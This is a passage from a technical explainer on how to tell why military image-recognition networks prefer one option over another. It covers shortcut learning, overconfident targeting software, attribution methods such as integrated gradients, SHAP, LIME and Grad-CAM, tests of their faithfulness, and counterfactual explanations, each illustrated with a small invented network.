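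The story may have grown out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled raising about half a century earlier, at a talk on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently nobody ever established whether he was right. The talk may have concerned a real project by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness.

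*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that biased data rarely ruin modern networks, partly because developers train them on large, varied collections of images and alter the images' brightness. This argument is reasonable for everyday photographs but weaker for military images, which may come from only a few places. Shaya's results show that a modern network can still go badly wrong when the scene changes.

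### The Air Force trial

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, outlined how an experimental target-recognition program had failed in a test. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident it was right 90% of the time.

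The 90% was therefore the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. A network can give a high probability to an input unlike anything in its training data, because formulas such as the softmax divide the total probability among the available options. An operator would have seen the high confidence on the screen and had no way to tell that the program was usually wrong.

Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed, and the account gives no separate result for each. It also omits the number of images and what counted as a correct answer. Shaya's experiments with civilian vehicles suggest that a change of angle alone could cause much of the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The tasks were different,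 so the similarity between 26% and Simpson's 25% is a coincidence, but both cases show that a good result from one viewpoint does not guarantee a good result from another.

### When a good test record may be enough

A test on representative cases is still the best evidence of how often a network will be right under similar conditions. Developers can add stress tests to look for particular weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that report accuracy separately for different groups of cases, change the conditions in a known way, or alter a single example to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

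A well-chosen stress test can reveal something about the reason. If developers showed the ground network a few objects with the right outline on unfamiliar ground, its errors would quickly suggest that it relied on the ground. But someone would first have to suspect that the ground mattered to choose that test. An article in Proceedings (2022), the US Naval Institute's magazine, warned that new military systems can seem to outperform existing technology in straightforward evaluations while the ways they may fail remain invisible.

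For some purposes, a good record may be all that users need. Joel Dudley helped build a network that forecasts patients' diagnoses. In *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, he told Scientific American that the network's opacity mattered less if clinical trials could show that its models were safe. Dudley pointed out that doctors already prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. The comparison holds only if the trial involves the same kind of patients the network will be used on and follows them long enough to see the outcomes.

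A person who can check each answer also needs an explanation less. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* favoured narrow uses in which operators have a good sense of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system. When a program labels something in a clear photograph as a ship, an analyst can check the label by looking at the photograph. A recommendation to put A ahead of B is harder to check. If an officer acts on A, nobody may ever find out whether B would have been better, and a meaningful test is difficult to build without known right answers.

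### Why inspecting the network does not settle it

Since a test examines only outputs, an engineer might look inside the network. Every weight and activation is available, and researchers have developed methods for probing them. Just reading these numbers rarely reveals the reason for a choice, as small changes to the invented network show.

The relevant information can be hard to find because it may be spread over many units. Suppose that h2's contribution of 0.4 to A's score came instead from ten units contributing 0.04 each. If the engineer switches off any one of them, A still wins by 3.76 to 3.6, so no single unit appears to matter. The engineer would have to switch off six to put B first. Real networks can spread information over far more connections. Alan Fern, a computer scientist interviewed by Scientific American, said that a complete explanation would have to trace the activity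 of every unit, and that the result would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. In the invented network, h1 is a mild example. It adds radar clarity to heat-image clarity, so a value of 1.7 could come from 0.9 and 0.8, or from 0.7 and 1.0. In an image network, one unit might respond both to wheels and to a certain kind of shadow, and an engineer who had seen it respond to wheels could easily mislabel it a wheel detector.

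Inputs sometimes have an effect only in combination. Suppose that h2 were max(0, 2·x3 + 2·x4 − 2.6). With a ground resemblance of 0.7 and an outline match of 0.8, h2 would still equal 0.4, and A would still win by 0.2. Setting either input to zero would reduce h2 to zero. If the engineer credited each input with the amount lost when it was removed, the credits would total 0.8, twice the inputs' combined contribution.

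The opposite problem arises when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose that h2 were the largest of 0, 2·x3 − 1 and 2·x4 − 1. A would keep its lead if either the ground resemblance or the outline match alone fell to zero. An engineer who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although B would win if both were gone. The MSTAR images contain this kind of redundancy. In Shaya's experiment, a network that saw only the area around the vehicle was right 98.5% of the time, and the network that saw only the strip of ground was right 73.3% of the time. These figures add up to 171.8%, so for at least 71% of the images, either part was enough for a correct answer.

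Finally, a recommendation may depend on several programs. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff observes that most explanation methods deal with single components. In Winikoff's hypothetical example, a self-driving car's image-recognition program fails to classify a person carrying packages as human, so the planner gives priority to avoiding the surrounding cars and the car hits the pedestrian. An explanation of the planner alone would miss the recognition error. Questions about a rejected option are even harder to answer, because the system needs either a record of how it might have chosen that option or a way to go back and explore the alternatives. For example, if a detection program had discarded option C before the ranking began, nothing in the ranking network could explain why C was missing.

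Each program in such a chain may also change. Apicella and colleagues note that retraining or replacing a model can alter decisions about individual cases even when overall accuracy stays the same. In a system like Maven, whose developers at one stage worked in 90-day cycles, an engineer might establish that version 2.3 relied on the ground, then find that version 2.4, with the same test score, relied on the outline.

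## Dividing the difference in score among the inputs

An engineer cannot determine from test results whether a network put A first because of the ground or because of the outline, so they need a method that examines one network and one case. The best-known methods produce an attribution, which divides a score, or a score margin, among the inputs by giving each one a number called its credit. When the method divides the margin, a positive credit means that the input raised A's score relative to B's, and a negative credit means the opposite.

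The small invented network is a useful check on these methods because its formula is short enough to read. Its margin is

m = A − B = max(0, 2·x3 − 1) − 0.2

Here x3, the ground resemblance, is 0.7, which makes m equal to 0.2. Radar clarity, heat-image clarity and outline match do not appear in the formula, so they should receive no credit. It is less obvious how much x3 should receive.

### Gradient times input

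The gradient of the margin is a list of slopes, one for each input. A slope is the rate at which the margin rises when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Software can compute all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. The simplest attribution multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

credit of xᵢ = xᵢ × (slope of m with respect to xᵢ)

If the network were only a weighted sum, these products would be exactly the terms of the sum. At x3 = 0.7 the slope is 2, so the ground resemblance gets a credit of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The slopes for the other three inputs are zero, so their credits are zero too.

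The method picks out the right input but gives too large an amount. Setting x3 to zero would lower the margin from 0.2 to −0.2, a change of 0.4. The margin stays flat until x3 reaches 0.5, then rises with a slope of 2 over the last 0.2, and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Gradient times input gives 1.4 because it applies the slope of 2 to the whole distance from zero to 0.7. The difference of 1.0 comes from the constant −1 inside h2, which gradient times input omits.

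*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same fault in a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10. If the input is 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient times input credits the input with 10.01. Just below 10, the credit is zero. A tiny change in a sensor reading could therefore make the credit jump while the score hardly changes.

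Slopes can also understate an input's effect. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then levels off. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the input receives no credit, even though the output would have been 0 without it.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid both faults by averaging the slope over a range of inputs. The engineer first chooses a baseline, x′, to represent the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, x, and measures the slopes along the way:

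IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂m/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average slope with respect to input i along the line, and the formula multiplies it by how far input i has moved from its baseline value. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient are enough to approximate the integral.

With a baseline of zero for every input, the slope for x3 is zero over the first 71% of the line and 2 over the remaining 29%, an average of about 0.57. Multiplying this average by 0.7 gives 0.4, the same change that setting x3 to zero produces.

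The match is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the credits always add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline:

IG₁ + IG₂ + IG₃ + IG₄ = m(x) − m(x′) = 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4

Since x3 is the only input that affects the margin, it receives the whole amount. When a network's inputs interact, completeness fixes only the sum of the credits, and an input's credit may differ from the effect of removing it.

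The method is also linear, so the credits for a difference between two scores are the differences between their credits. An engineer can explain A and B separately and subtract, or explain the margin directly, and get the same result:

| Input | Credit towards A | Credit towards B | Credit towards the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar clarity | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Heat-image clarity | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
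| Ground resemblance | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Outline match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of foil. If the engineer had used a ground resemblance of 0.9 as the baseline, the margin there would have been 0.6, and the ground would have received a credit of −0.4. Both results are correct, because the ground helped A compared with no resemblance but hurt it compared with a closer resemblance. An operator who sees a credit without its baseline cannot tell what the input was compared with.

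Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, a black baseline for pictures also gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on a dark shadow.

### Shapley values

Another way to divide a total comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players had won together. Applied to a network, it adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every possible order:

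φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the number of inputs overall, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. For the choice of A over B, the output v is the margin. If absent inputs count as zero, x3 adds 0.4 in all 24 orders of the four inputs, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

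The averaging is more useful when inputs act in combination. In the variant where h2 = max(0, 2·x3 + 2·x4 − 2.6), removing the ground resemblance and the outline match one at a time gave credits that totalled 0.8, twice their combined contribution. With Shapley values, whichever of the two is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.4, so each receives an average of 0.2 and the credits sum to the correct total of 0.4.

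In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used version. They proved that Shapley values are the only credits of this additive kind with three properties: the credits add up to the output, absent inputs receive nothing, and an input's credit never falls when the network changes so that the input contributes more.

Few networks can run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a definition of absence, which the proof does not provide. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known inputs. This can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose that in the data an outline match of 0.8 and a ground resemblance of 0.7 always occur together, and that the average margin is −0.2. If knowing either value raises the expected margin to 0.2, the two inputs share the rise of 0.4 equally. The outline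 match receives 0.2, although its weight in the network is zero.

An engineer can avoid this by filling in absent inputs independently of the known ones, but the network may then receive combinations that were absent from its training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. An operator whose display reports "SHAP values" therefore needs to know which definition was used, because only one guarantees a value of zero for an input the network doesn't use.

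The amount of computation is another difficulty. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, too many to try in every order, so software samples some of the orders or treats groups of pixels as single inputs.

Shapley values for one option's score don't explain why the network preferred that option to another. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses the values to sort factors into those for and against a classification. If an engineer did this with A's raw score, radar clarity would count in A's favour, even though it favoured B just as much. With only two options, explaining A's probability instead would avoid this problem, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. But probabilities flatten out near 1, which shrinks the credit each input receives. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend working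 with the scores that enter the softmax.

### LIME

The methods based on slopes need access to the network's weights. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only the ability to run the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple formula to the network's behaviour around a single case. For a picture, the steps are:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
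2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few patches, perhaps ten, that best predicts the recorded outputs.

The weights in that sum are the credits. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

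where f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, π(z) measures how closely the copy resembles the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with no penalty and one particular choice of π, the credits are Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. For a contrastive explanation, the engineer can make f the margin. Suppose LIME switches each input in the invented network between its actual value and zero. The margin is then exactly −0.2 when the ground resemblance is off and 0.2 when it is on, so a good fit assigns that input 0.4. Explaining A and B separately and then subtracting may give a different answer, because LIME may have picked different patches for each.

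LIME has exposed shortcuts that a test missed. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier (not a neural network) that was 94% accurate at distinguishing newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. In one message, LIME credited words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

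LIME's altered copies are generated at random, so two runs on the same picture can give different credits. *Developing the sensitivity of LIME for better machine learning explanation* examined LIME's reliability in a military setting, using a small network that sorted pictures into "gun-wielder" and "non-wielder". Averaging several LIME outputs for the same picture improved the method's sensitivity, but it cannot correct a poor choice of patches, since every run would share that choice.

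### Grad-CAM heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that received the most credit. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image networks, builds one from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. Such networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter k produces a grid of activations, Aᵏ, that records where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the score y over the Z cells of each grid:

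αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its αₖ, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ)

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretched over the whole picture. If a small vehicle and the ground beside it fell in the same cell, the map could not show which of them had mattered.

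Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, so y can be the margin between A and B. A filter that supports both equally then gets a weight of zero. The subtraction must happen before negative values are removed, so subtracting two finished heat maps does not give the same result.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, made Grad-CAM contrastive by a slightly different route. They replaced the score with a loss, the measure of error that training uses, calculated as if the foil were the right answer. With the standard loss for classification, the slope is

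p₁·(slope of y₁) + … + pₙ·(slope of yₙ) − (slope of the foil's score)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the network gives to the n classes. With only two options, this is the slope of the margin multiplied by the probability of the fact, about 0.55 in the invented network. With more options, the others also enter the sum in proportion to their probabilities. The result is close to an explanation of the margin only when the network is nearly certain of the fact.

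The examples come from civilian pictures. The ordinary heat map for why a network saw a spoonbill covered the bird's body. The map for why it saw a spoonbill rather than a flamingo highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in a flamingo. For a bull mastiff rather than a boxer, the map highlighted the snout. But a network trained on 1,000 classes has 999 alternatives for each picture, and most of those for the mastiff, such as a golf ball or a minibus, gave the same map of the dog's face. A contrast therefore added information mainly when the alternative was similar to the network's choice, as two candidates at the top of a ranking often are.

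These maps are plausible because they highlight what a person would expect, but Prabhushankar and colleagues did not test whether the neck or the snout drove the scores.

### Chess moves and pictures from drones

Most studies of attribution concern what a picture or a text contains. Chess is closer to a choice between courses of action, because the program must select one move from several. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a University of Debrecen thesis, adapted LIME to a chess-playing program and tested it on 102 puzzles. The adapted method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

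Its main contribution is a way to handle inputs that cannot be removed. Earlier methods estimated a chess piece's importance by taking it off the board, but a position without a king is illegal. The thesis instead moves the piece to another square. Military plans have many such inputs. An aircraft always has a position, for example, and setting its coordinates to zero only puts it somewhere else. The success with chess is encouraging, but a chess program, unlike a military commander, sees the whole board and works under fixed rules.

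The NASA paper *Towards Explainability of UAV-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification*, by Dolph, Tran and Allen, displays a network's activations layer by layer for a photograph of an airliner. The first layer picked out edges and contours, but a late layer showed almost nothing that a person could interpret. Projecting that late layer back onto the photograph showed that different units emphasised the wings, the engines or the landing gear. These projections show what the units responded to, but they do not divide the score for "airliner" among those units.

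In pictures from a drone, another network mistook a trailer for a truck and a shadow for a person. Dolph and colleagues suggested that the trailer's boxy shape may have contributed. Dividing the difference in score between "truck" and the correct label among the inputs could have tested that idea, if the network had an output for that label.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency reviewed such techniques for military networks. According to the summary in We Count's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency found them useful mainly to developers looking for bugs, and thought more research was needed to establish whether they help operators or help ensure that systems comply with the law.

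### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Except in toy examples, nobody knows the correct credits in advance. A deletion test therefore checks an attribution indirectly, by removing the inputs with the highest credits and measuring how much the output changes. If the attribution is faithful, the change should be large.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a deletion test on contrastive attributions with a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. To explain why the network chose 8 rather than 3, they subtracted each pixel's credit towards 3 from its credit towards 8. They then erased up to 157 of the pixels with the largest positive differences, or 20% of the image, and measured the shift in the log-odds between the two digits, which equals the shift in the score margin. Over 1,000 images, the largest shifts came from a version of their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares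 each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so errors like the 1.4 in the invented network were apparently uncommon with these digits. Such errors were more visible in simulated DNA, where gradient times input sometimes gave large credit to weak matches with the pattern the network was meant to detect.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that deleting pixels can produce unnatural pictures, and that this alone may lower the score. This may have happened with the radar images that had no ground. Researchers can retrain the network on the altered pictures ("remove and retrain"), but then, like Shaya, they are testing a new network.

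*GradCFA* (2026) tests an input's importance without deleting it. The test holds the input at its actual value and searches for changes to the others that would reverse the decision. In data on credit applications, the search could not reverse the decision within its limit of attempts when the record of earlier defaults was fixed. In data on obesity, fixing a person's weight lowered the score for successful reversals to 0.18. Fixing less important inputs hindered the search less. In the invented network, no change to the other three inputs can put B first if x3 stays at 0.7.

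Some researchers instead check whether a heat map covers the object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from Grad-CAM maps and reported that 56.5% of the network's top answers failed the localisation test, compared with 61.1% for maps made from plain gradients. This is a poor test of faithfulness for a network that may use a shortcut. If a network recognises a vehicle by the ground around it, a faithful map should highlight the ground and would therefore fail the test.

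Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A faithful map should change as the network loses its training. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards and discards negative values, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network.

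Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In one example, people could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input and so keep some of the picture's structure. But the signs of the credits had changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) A viewer who looked only at the bright areas would miss the change in signs, which matters most in a contrastive attribution, where the signs separate what favoured A from what favoured B.

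In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Integrated gradients still produced maps for them that an analyst could have mistaken for sensible explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that the results of the weight test depend on the pictures. It used tasks with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The test may therefore have underrated guided backpropagation, though researchers still need to explain why its maps changed so little when the weights were randomized in the original experiments. Passing proves fairly little, because a map can change with the weights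 and still credit the wrong inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them, as Maven's do.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different answers for the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them often encountered such disagreements. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

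Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of inputs that two methods both place among the k most important:

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

The methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey, citing the same experiments, put the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction below 0.5.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In a variant of the invented network, either of two causes is enough, and h2 is the largest of 0, 2·x3 − 1 and 2·x4 − 1. The ground resemblance of 0.7 alone would produce 0.4, and the outline match of 0.8 would produce 0.6 with or without it. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give all 0.6 to the outline match, because it is the larger of the two at every point on the line. Shapley values give 0.4 to the outline match and 0.2 to the ground, because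 the ground contributes when it is added first. Both sets of credits add up to 0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Shapley values give a better warning to an operator who wants to know whether the ground could have put A first without the outline.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This could spare an engineer some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and the training produces a different network from the one people wanted explained.

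Some inputs rise and fall together, as the ground resemblance and outline match did when every test picture came from the same stretch of ground. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of two such inputs can be both faithful to each trained model and the same across models. For any model that relies more on one input, there is an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. In simulated data, the order of the two inputs flipped about half the time when their effects were equal. When the effects differed by 0.10, it still flipped 48% of the time with ordinary SHAP and 34% with a variant that treats inputs as if someone had set them by hand. An engineer can still explain one frozen network, but the explanation may not hold for the next version.

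Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The main assumptions they cite are the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, what counts as an absent input, and how a method alters the copies of the input it tests. Anyone reporting a contrastive attribution would also need to state the foil.

### What the credits cannot guarantee

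An operator cannot infer from the ground resemblance's credit of 0.4 that a slightly better match would have helped A even more, although in the invented network it would have. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They imagine a user who sees only the credits and must choose between two descriptions of the network, for example that its output rises with a certain input or that it falls. The user's sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second description when it is true, and the specificity is the chance of choosing the first when it is true. Each is calculated for the network that makes it lowest. Choosing by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that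 add up to 1. For networks of moderate complexity, seeing the credits does not guarantee the user a higher total.

A second invented network shows how this can happen. Its margin is 2·x3 − max(0, 4·x3 − 1.8) − 0.2, which rises at first and then falls:

| Ground resemblance | Margin, original network | Margin, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
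| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the ground resemblance is 0.7, A leads by 0.2 in both networks. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign the ground resemblance a credit of 0.4 in each network. Raising it to 0.8 doubles A's lead in the original network but removes it in the second. The credit is correct for the change from zero to 0.7, but it doesn't show how A's lead changes near 0.7.

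The theorem is narrower than some later accounts suggest. It does not cover networks that are simple weighted sums, and it concerns the worst-case network, so it does not show that credits usually mislead. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets of tables and images. They note that plain gradients are often more reliable for questions about very small changes. In the example, the two networks have slopes of 2 and −2 at 0.7, so plain gradients tell them apart.

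They advise settling on the question first, then running the network many times on inputs chosen to answer it. Here, two extra runs, at 0.6 and 0.8, would be enough. A picture with thousands of pixels can be changed in too many ways to test them all, so the engineer also needs a way to choose which changes to test.

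## Finding the smallest change that would reverse the choice

An engineer can have software search for the input closest to the original for which the foil would have scored higher, instead of guessing which changes to test. For the invented network, the result is a counterfactual explanation such as "If the ground resemblance had been 0.59 instead of 0.7, the program would have recommended B." Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people, partly because a reader can use one without understanding how the network works inside.

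### The search as an equation

Whereas training adjusts the weights, Wachter and colleagues keep them fixed and adjust the input. Their software looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the network's output for the changed input x′, and y′ is the desired output. To explain a choice of A over B, f can be A's score minus B's, and y′ a number slightly below zero, so that B leads. The squared term penalizes missing y′, and d(x, x′) penalizes moving away from the original input. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts compared with distance. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

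For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x₁′| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x₂′| / MAD₂ + …

MAD₁ is the median absolute deviation of the first input, which measures how far its values typically lie from their median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count less if the input varies a lot in the data. Adding absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

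Suppose that the ground resemblance, x3, has a MAD of 0.1 and that the target margin is −0.02. The best answer then depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Ground resemblance in the best x′ | Margin | Option ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.200 | A |
| 100 | 0.6025 | 0.005 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.59125 | −0.0175 | B |

The two options tie when x3 is 0.6, so lowering x3 from 0.7 to just under 0.6 reverses the choice. Changing any of the other three inputs would increase the distance from the original input without changing the margin between the options, so the search leaves them unchanged.

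The choice of distance can greatly affect which change the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race, recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change that would produce an average prediction. With a plain sum of squares, the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the search changed the exam score for all five students, left their earlier grades unchanged, and changed race to white for the two black students.

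That last result was evidence that the network used race. But if the search doesn't change race, the network may still use it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the ways an output depends on the inputs.

### What an operator learns

A counterfactual comes close to meeting Lipton's Difference Condition automatically, because it cites a difference between an input that led to A and one that would have led to B. It also gives the operator the direction and size of the change needed, which attributions do not. Integrated gradients gave the same credits for the original network and the second one, whose margin rises and then falls, but the nearest counterfactuals differ. The ground resemblance has to fall just below 0.6 in the original network and rise just above 0.8 in the second.

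The search can also reveal a backup cause that removing inputs one at a time would miss. In the variant where either the ground or the outline is enough to put A first, the search would show that both must fall below 0.6 before B wins.

The operator still doesn't know why the network switches at 0.6, whether the recorded value of 0.7 was accurate, or whether the ground is a good reason to prefer A. A single counterfactual also doesn't prove that the network ignores the outline match. The engineer could hold the ground resemblance fixed and search the other inputs for a change that reverses the choice, as in the *GradCFA* test, but in a large network a failed search may only mean that the software missed one.

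Several changes may also be equally small. In the variant where the ground and the outline work in combination, with h2 = max(0, 2·x3 + 2·x4 − 2.6), B wins if either the ground resemblance or the outline match falls by just over 0.1, or if each falls by just over 0.05. If both inputs have the same MAD, all three changes are equally large. Under a distance based on squares, the change split between both inputs would be the smallest. An operator who saw only one of these answers might blame the ground, the outline or both, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the network.

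Wachter and colleagues suggest starting the search from several random points and presenting the different answers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends producing several counterfactuals for each picture, ideally changing one concept in each, so that together they reveal all the relevant features. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues enforce variety by preventing each new search from repeating an earlier change. For a network that recognised blond people in photographs, they found that either darkening the hair or making the face look more masculine could reverse the answer. The second change exposed a shortcut that a single counterfactual could easily have missed.

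### Features that are present and features that are missing

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what a patient lacks. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which could mean flu or pneumonia. The absence of chills and sputum points to flu. The paper uses two medical terms, pertinent positive and pertinent negative. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features that would be enough on its own for the same classification. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the classification if added.

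To find a pertinent negative, their software searches for an addition, δ, that minimises

c · max(m(x + δ), −κ) + β · Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ · R(x + δ)

Here m is the lead of the original class over its closest rival. The first term rewards a change of class until the rival leads by κ. The next two keep the addition small and confined to a few features. R measures how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore typical examples, restores the changed input. A large error suggests that the input is unrealistic. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative importance of the terms.

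The software searches for a pertinent positive in a similar way, except that it may only keep parts of the original and must preserve the class. In the invented network, if absent inputs count as zero, the pertinent positive is a ground resemblance of just over 0.6. With only that input present, A scores slightly more than 0.2 and B scores 0.2. This network has no pertinent negative, because A stays ahead however much any input rises. In the second network, about 0.1 of extra ground resemblance would be a pertinent negative.

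Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. For a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. Because the formula accepts any rival class as the foil, the software picked 5 without input from the user. To explain why A beat B in particular, an engineer would have to define m as A's lead over B.

"Adding" something is easy to define for white strokes on a black background, but a colour photograph has no pixel value that means "empty". In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) define adding as strengthening named attributes, such as makeup or high cheekbones, without weakening any others. A separate classifier measures each attribute. In one of their examples, a network classified a face as not smiling because the face lacked high cheekbones.

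These names are only as reliable as the classifiers behind them. The "oval face" classifier was right 63.7% of the time, yet that attribute appears in two of the five main examples. The rule against removing attributes was also a penalty, not a strict limit, so the software sometimes broke it, as in one explanation that removed a woman's bangs.

Luss and colleagues asked 200 people working in information technology, in two surveys of 100, to rate explanations of a face classifier. The contrastive explanations had a slight advantage over LIME and Grad-CAM, mainly because of the pertinent negatives. The pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. But the pertinent negatives came with a written list of changes, while participants had to interpret the other explanations from pictures, so the list may account for some of the advantage. Participants' ratings of how useful an explanation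 seemed also don't show whether they understood the classifier correctly.

### Changes too small to see

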